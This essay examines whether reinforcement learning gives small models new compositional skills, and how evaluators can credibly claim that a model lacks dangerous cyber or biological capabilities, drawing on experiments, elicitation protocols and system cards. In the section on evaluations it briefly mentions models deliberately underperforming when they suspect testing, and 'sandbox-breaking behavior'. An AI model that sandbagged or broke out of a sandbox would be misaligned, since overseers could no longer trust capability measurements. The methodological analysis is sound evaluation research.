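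Direct RL worked less well on the harder MATH problems, so Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same 50 billion tokens scored higher before RL but gained no more from it than the smaller model. Adding 10 billion tokens of maths text to the smaller model's pre-training made its gain from RL much larger. More than 1 billion of those tokens were solutions to MATH-style problems, which gave the model more training on the kind of problem in the test. This fits what Zhao and colleagues found on MATH-500 with OpenMathInstruct2. In both cases, how much a model gained from the same RL depended heavily on its pre-training data.

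### Learning to combine two skills

A model might know every step of a solution without having put the steps together. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RL can teach a model to combine steps, using functions that change strings of characters. For example, if *f* reverses a string and *g* doubles its last letter, *f* turns "cat" into "tac", and *g* turns that into "tacc". The model first learned single functions. The researchers then applied RL to problems that required more than one function and tested the model on combinations it had not seen.

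The model learned to solve the new combinations, including some with more functions than any problem in its RL training. It also got better at combining skills in a different task, if it already had the individual skills for that task. Training it to predict the next token on the same data produced none of these results. This is good evidence against the idea that RL can only make complete, familiar solutions more common.

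The results depended heavily on what the model practised during RL. In a blog post about the experiment, Yuan and colleagues explain that RL on single functions made the model better at those functions but did not teach it to combine them, whereas RL on even simple combinations did. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result for maths problems. After RL on separate skills, models often scored above 69 per cent on each skill but mostly failed problems that combined them. Training on combined tasks may work better, since *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that it also improves the individual skills.

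Others have found that RL on combinations can fail too. In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on algebra problems and then applied RL to chains of three to five such problems. RL substantially improved performance on these chains if the fine-tuning had included chains of two, but brought no improvement if it had included only single problems, even though the model could solve each part separately. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

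The most likely explanation is that some models occasionally produce a correct combination by chance and others never do. If every attempt fails, GRPO provides no learning signal. Qu built an experiment that can test this directly.

### Qu's experiment

Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applied to 47362, F gives 73624 and G gives 77362. The order matters, since F then G gives 03624, while G then F gives 73627. Each test problem required two to four operations and included both F and G. The checker required every intermediate string to be right, so passing by luck was very unlikely.

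Three small models, two from Alibaba and one from Google, each received six kinds of supervised training. Some versions learned only F, and others learned both operations. Some then trained on 100 or 300 worked combinations. Qu tested every version with 64 attempts at each of 150 problems and applied the same RL to it three times. The table gives the average single-attempt success rate before and after RL.

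| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

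In the fourth row, all three models had learned F and G and carried out both operations almost perfectly when asked for one at a time, but none solved a single test problem in 64 attempts. RL raised Gemma's score to 47.6 per cent but left the two Qwen models at zero.

Qu found in Gemma's training logs that, before RL, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 RL training problems at least once in 64 attempts. That could be as few as 6 correct answers in 128,000 attempts. The test, with 9,600 attempts in all, could easily have missed a success rate this low. Even a model that succeeded once in every 3,200 attempts would have a 5 per cent chance of failing them all.

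Rare success is therefore a good explanation for Gemma's improvement, but Qu arrived at this explanation after seeing the result and describes the check only for Gemma. If the Qwen models had also solved a few training problems, something else must have limited their improvement. Gemma's improvement was also uneven. After RL, Gemma solved 50.0 per cent of the problems with 64 attempts, barely more than with one. Across the three runs, it had therefore learned to solve some problems almost every time and others not at all.

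The effect of the same 100 combinations depended heavily on what a model already knew. After learning only F, all three models still scored zero, before and after RL. After learning F and G, Qwen3-1.7B reached 6.4 per cent with the 100 combinations and 45.2 per cent after RL. The combinations can't have taught it everything it needed, because the version that hadn't learned G still scored zero. This comparison is better evidence that the single skills matter than a test of only those skills would be.

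RL also raised the share of test problems that this version of Qwen3 could solve in 64 attempts from 18.0 to 48.2 per cent, so it did more than make existing solutions more frequent. The version that had seen 300 worked combinations could already solve 89.3 per cent in 64 attempts before RL, so RL mostly made it more reliable. Results from one model with the same skills can therefore support either side of the dispute, depending on how many worked combinations it has seen.

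*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar pattern in problems that combine four of 21 string functions. Direct RL left the model below 3 per cent. Training on worked combinations brought it to about 40 per cent, and further RL brought it to about 50 per cent, with half the token budget of the direct run. Most of the gain came from the supervised examples, whereas in Qu's experiment a few examples made a much larger gain from RL possible.

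### Coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a mathematical account of why rare successes matter. They compare the base model with a reference source of good answers, and ask how often the base model makes those answers too rare to find. With π for the reference source and p₀ for the base model, they define

Cov_N = P[π(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ≥ N]

Cov_N is the chance that, when a question *x* and then an answer *y* are drawn from the reference source, the source gives that answer at least N times the probability that the base model does. If the source gives a particular solution to 47 × 36 a probability of 50 per cent and the base model gives it 0.1 per cent, the ratio is 500, so the solution counts as missing when N is 100 but not when N is 1,000. Despite the name, a lower Cov_N means better coverage.

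Chen and colleagues prove that this quantity governs a procedure called Best-of-N, in which a model makes N attempts and a checker keeps the best one. A low value is both necessary and sufficient for the procedure to do nearly as well as the reference source, with a number of attempts proportional to N. The average loss in pre-training can be a poor guide to this. Take two invented models and a reference source that always answers correctly:

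- Model H gives every good answer a tenth of the probability that the source does. Its average extra loss per answer is ln 10, or about 2.3.
- Model I matches the source on 90 per cent of questions but makes good answers to the rest a million times rarer. Its average extra loss is 0.1 × ln 1,000,000, or about 1.4.

Model I has the lower loss and does far better with one attempt per question. But with 100 attempts per question, Model H solves almost all of the questions, while Model I still fails on about a tenth of them. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on a graph problem, the comparable measure of loss kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse.

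The theory fits Qu's results and Bansal and colleagues' finding that the base model's pass@k predicts its score after RL. But the proof is about Best-of-N, which samples from a fixed model. RL updates the model, so early successes on easy problems can make harder ones reachable later. For GRPO, Chen and colleagues say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. They also assume that the pre-training data contains good answers to the task reasonably often, so the theory doesn't explain how a model trained only on text about F and G first produces a combination of them.

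Testers normally can't compute Cov_N for a real model either, because they don't know the reference source's probabilities. They have to rely on repeated attempts instead.

### From small models to large ones

The main objection to this work is that the models are tiny and many of the tasks are artificial. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, 100 times as many as the largest model any of these groups pre-trained. Rotating a string of digits has one correct procedure, and a program can check every step. In a real proof, the hard part may be deciding which steps to take.

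*Echo Chamber* gives the best reason to doubt that such results hold across model sizes. Models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters were trained on the same text and had the same kind of RL, but ended up using different formats most often. Since the result changed that much between two small models, it would be rash to extend it to one with hundreds of billions of parameters. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their findings hold for the largest models, and that their corpus contained more maths than a typical one.

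Zhao and colleagues reply that studies of larger models also have a problem, because researchers who don't know what was in the pre-training data can draw false conclusions about what RL does. The random-reward experiments on Qwen support this argument.

The tasks are also less artificial than the objection suggests. Zhao's and Bansal's teams tested their models on GSM8K and MATH. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, the game of combining numbers to reach a target, and found that RL helped with longer problems and with forms of expression that had not appeared in training. Some forms remained difficult even when they needed no more steps than others, so the number of steps would not have predicted where the model failed.

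How much the objection matters depends on the claim. One convincing example is enough to refute the view that RL can never teach a model a new combination of skills, and it can come from a small model working on strings. Failures are harder to generalise. A larger model has read far more text in which people combine skills, and may be more likely to find a correct combination by accident. Gemma and the Qwen models were of similar size and had the same training on F and G, yet only Gemma improved. Their earlier training may be the reason. Neither Alibaba nor Google has fully disclosed it, so even Qu's experiment doesn't control everything the models had read.

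The numerical thresholds are the results least likely to carry over to other models or tasks. Nothing suggests that 1 per cent exposure, 4 billion tokens or 100 worked combinations would be the right figure elsewhere. The requirement that the model succeed at least some of the time is more likely to carry over, because it follows from how GRPO works with a right-or-wrong reward, whatever the size of the model.

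A useful next experiment would repeat Qu's comparison on the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3. Before starting, researchers could search the OLMo 3 corpus for combinations of the chosen operations. They could also count every model's rare successes on its RL training problems, even if the model doesn't improve. If the larger model combined the operations without being given worked examples, they could check whether the corpus contained any.

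## When can one say that a model lacks a skill?

Wrongly claiming that a model can't multiply does little harm. A wrong claim that it lacks skills relevant to weapons or cyberattacks matters more, because developers use such claims to decide who may have access to a model and with what restrictions. These decisions concern finished models, but testers of base models face the same problem in showing that a skill is missing.

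### One success and many failures

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that, during expert-led testing, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined several weaknesses into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. The model also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. Failures on other tasks would not weaken this evidence. Once testers have checked that a model didn't copy a known answer and that its result was marked correctly, one success proves that the model can do the task under those conditions.

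A single success may not prove a broader claim. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as Critical, the top level in its safety rules, if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Breaking into one browser would not meet the first condition, which requires success against many systems.

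The weight of a failure depends on how likely the test was to reveal the skill. Let π be the tester's initial probability that the model has the skill, and *s* the chance that the tester's methods would bring it out if it did. After a failure,

P(skill | failure) = π × (1 − s) / [π × (1 − s) + (1 − π)]

Suppose a tester starts by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a skill (π = 0.5), and the test has a 60 per cent chance of revealing the skill if the model has it (*s* = 0.6). If the model fails, the tester should still think there is a 29 per cent chance that it has the skill. If *s* is 0.95, this falls to 5 per cent. A genuine success raises it to 100 per cent whatever *s* is.

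Testers seldom know *s*, although they could estimate it by trying the same methods on models known to have the skill. Repeating a test helps less than it seems to. Even 64 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of nearly 5 per cent, and a faulty tool that caused the first failure will probably cause the rest.

Careful developers therefore sometimes decline to say whether a model has a skill. In August 2026, before it had placed Astra at the Critical level, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. When it launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the stricter safeguards.

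### Making failures more informative

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a checklist for getting the best performance out of them. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends prompts that break a task into parts, tools such as a Python interpreter, and picking the best of several answers. Testers can also put the model inside an agent scaffold, software that guides it through repeated steps, or have several copies criticise each other. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

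The checklist also includes a baseline and a pilot study, and AISI's researchers report the methods that failed as well as those that worked. Readers need a record of the failed methods to judge how hard the testers tried.

A model may fail a test for an incidental reason that someone could fix, such as a broken tool. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, calls such failures "spurious" in the resources accompanying its example protocol for systems that act on their own. It warns that discounting failures can lead testers to overestimate a model if some of those failures were real. Reading test transcripts helps to tell the two apart. When AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts of its own tests, it found refusals and faults in the use of tools as well as real weaknesses in the models.

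Trials with human participants need the same scrutiny. In a 2025 laboratory study, access to language models did not give novices a clear advantage. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research institute RAND later examined the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. This bad advice was an obstacle in addition to the novices' lack of hands-on experience. A model that gives better advice might help them more, so the result is weak evidence about newer models.

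Refusals can make a model look less skilled than it is. GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI's biology model, has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra but looser limits on what it will answer. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports results from OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2 per cent of the questions and scored 63.3 per cent, while Rosalind refused 9.4 per cent and scored 78.3 per cent. Dividing each model's score by the share of questions it answered gives roughly 89 per cent for Astra and 86 per cent for Rosalind, so refusals seem to explain the whole gap.

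OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct. Rosalind scored 85.0 per cent on this measure, above OpenAI's 80 per cent guideline for high capability. The adjustment probably overestimates what the model knows, but that is safer than underestimating it.

Developers can also test versions of a model without the usual safety training. SecureBio received access to such a version of a later OpenAI model on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Those eighteen days are short compared with the months or years that users will have to find better methods.

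Fine-tuning can give a model practice that no prompt does, so failure after a serious attempt at fine-tuning is better evidence that the model lacks a skill than failure after prompting. If fine-tuning succeeds, it may have brought out a skill or created one, but the difference often doesn't matter for a safety decision. If an attacker could afford the same training, the developer should plan for the result.

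The computing budget also limits what testers can conclude. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how success changed as the token budget per task grew. About 8 per cent of its narrow cybersecurity challenges were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. No model completed a longer exercise, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with less than 30 million. AISI also estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task the best models complete 80 per cent of the time from about 2 hours of human work to 14.

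A claim that a model lacks a skill is more credible if its success rate has levelled off by the time the computing budget runs out. If the rate is still rising at that point, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most when a model can check its work, for example by running code.

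All of these methods will miss some skills, so developers also leave a safety margin by applying safeguards before they have proof of danger. METR designed its 2024 protocol to avoid being "overly conservative", since too wide a margin would restrict harmless models. The right margin depends on who might misuse the model, because a lone novice can't afford all the methods available to a well-funded team.

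Most tests also assume that the model is trying, but a model could deliberately underperform if it suspected it was being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, except its twin, Fable 5.2.

### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, a non-profit that develops tests of general reasoning, published two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games without instructions. The score depends partly on how many actions a model needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that shows the model each game and carries out its moves. The same model scored 99.9 per cent with a harness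 that uses OpenAI's own way of managing the model's context.

The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

OpenAI had already found that this mattered for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its explanation.

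ARC Prize also varied Astra's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Under the standard harness, Astra's score rose by 21 points, then 16, 4.5 and 3.4 as effort increased from low to maximum. A tester who saw only those results would have had good reason to think that Astra was levelling off in the sixties. With the other harness, it scored 96.7 per cent at the lowest effort setting. A plateau therefore supports the claim that a model lacks a skill only under the set-up tested.

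Both scores are useful. The standard harness score lets readers compare models from different developers on equal terms, and the other score shows what a model can do with features its developer built for it. Comparing one kind of score with the other is a mistake, which news sites made when they set Astra's 99.9 per cent against Sol's 7.8 per cent from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did this.

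Astra is a finished model, not a base model. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, which the standard harness removed. A base model has had no such training, so the 37-point gap doesn't show how much a base model's score would improve with better software. The general lesson still applies, but a base model is more likely to be missing a few solved examples than stored reasoning. Testing a base model is also harder in one respect, because there is no finished product whose settings testers could copy.

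### A threshold that Anthropic says its model has not crossed

Developers publish safety test results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, covers two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it could give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model crosses it if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

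Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model has crossed CB-1, and treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had. It has "determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross" CB-2, although it says in the summary that it holds this judgement "with some uncertainty". Anthropic therefore assumes that the model has crossed the lower threshold when in doubt, but does not do the same for the higher one. It partly makes up for this by giving the model stricter biological safeguards than it gave weaker models.

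The automated tests do little to support the finding. In one, Mythos 5.1 had to predict the measured function of RNA sequences and design new ones. Dyno Therapeutics had set the same task for 57 people with relevant skills, and the sequences were unpublished, so contamination is unlikely to explain a good result. The model did better than three quarters of the people at design and nine tenths at prediction. In another test, it used general knowledge to predict which altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble, and did better than a specialised protein model.

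Anthropic describes success on these tasks as a "necessary but insufficient" sign of the ability to design new sequences or predict their properties. If Mythos 5.1 had failed despite good elicitation, Anthropic could have argued that it lacked a prerequisite for CB-2. Because it passed, the argument that it lacks the capability depends on the judgement of people who worked with it.

Biology experts gave the model's help a median rating of 2 out of 4, which means it saved them meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable colleague, while a third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4, the rating for help at the level of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic lists four disqualifying weaknesses: the model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misrepresented published findings, and made laboratory plans that ignored practical limits.

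Another exercise gave contrary evidence. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three with general microbiologists, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Anthropic accepts that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario. Five teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and the specialists weren't necessarily the world-leading experts that CB-2 refers to. Still, the exercise was a more direct test than the RNA task of whether a model can substitute for expertise.

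Anthropic acknowledges that the experts generally used an earlier version without the usual safety training, which may have had more pronounced weaknesses than the final model. Better prompts and software partly fixed the problems, but gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". These gaps are the best evidence for the finding because they remained after people had tried to fix them. The evidence would be stronger with a record of the hours spent and the methods tried.

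Later findings build on this one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from three weeks later, argues that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its disqualifying weaknesses. This argument is reasonable if the earlier finding was right, but it carries over any mistake in that finding. A series of modest gains can also add up to a large one that no single comparison shows. In June, Anthropic had already called its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

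Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees but asks what score would have changed the decision. In one exercise, graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. I think Mowshowitz is right to ask, because if Anthropic had said beforehand that, for example, two plans scoring 6 or more would cross the threshold, outsiders could check the conclusion against the results.

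### What the training data could add

Knowledge of the corpus would help most with skills that depend on rare, specific facts. Suppose a developer removed the documents containing those facts, measured how many the filter had missed, and found that the model failed even with good elicitation. Poor prompting might still explain the failure, but the removal of the facts from the corpus would be separate evidence that the model lacks the skill. The evidence would be stronger still if the model was slow to learn the material in further training, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were.

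Outsiders can't make this argument for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic describes the model's training data as a mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, cleaned with methods including deduplication and classification. A tester can't learn from this description which subjects the classifiers removed, or whether synthetic text from another model put some of the same facts back in different words.

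Even a perfect filter can remove only the documents that state a fact, and a model may be able to infer that fact from the documents that remain. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked fish oil to thinner blood, while others linked thicker blood to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. He proposed fish oil as a treatment, although he had found no paper that connected the two. A filter for documents about treating Raynaud's with fish oil would have found nothing to delete, but a model trained on both sets of papers could still have made the connection.

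Dangerous knowledge can be spread over harmless documents in the same way. Filtering is therefore better evidence that a model doesn't know a published method than that it couldn't devise a new one, and CB-2 is about devising new ones. The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found that it reliably recombined and extended published knowledge but seldom produced anything they considered new. That weakness is in the model's reasoning, and a list of its training documents wouldn't show whether the next model will share it. A developer could filter out the background knowledge too, but that would remove a lot of ordinary biology.

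A model can also gain a skill without training data aimed at it. Anthropic did not specifically train Claude Opus 5 for cyber tasks and thinks its cyber skills probably come from general improvement. If so, the absence of specialist security exercises from a corpus would be weak evidence that a model couldn't attack a computer, especially if the corpus contained millions of ordinary programs.

Testers of Mythos 5.1 also generally let it search the web. A developer who claims a model lacks a skill because its training data was filtered therefore has to say whether the claim covers the model alone or the model with a search engine.
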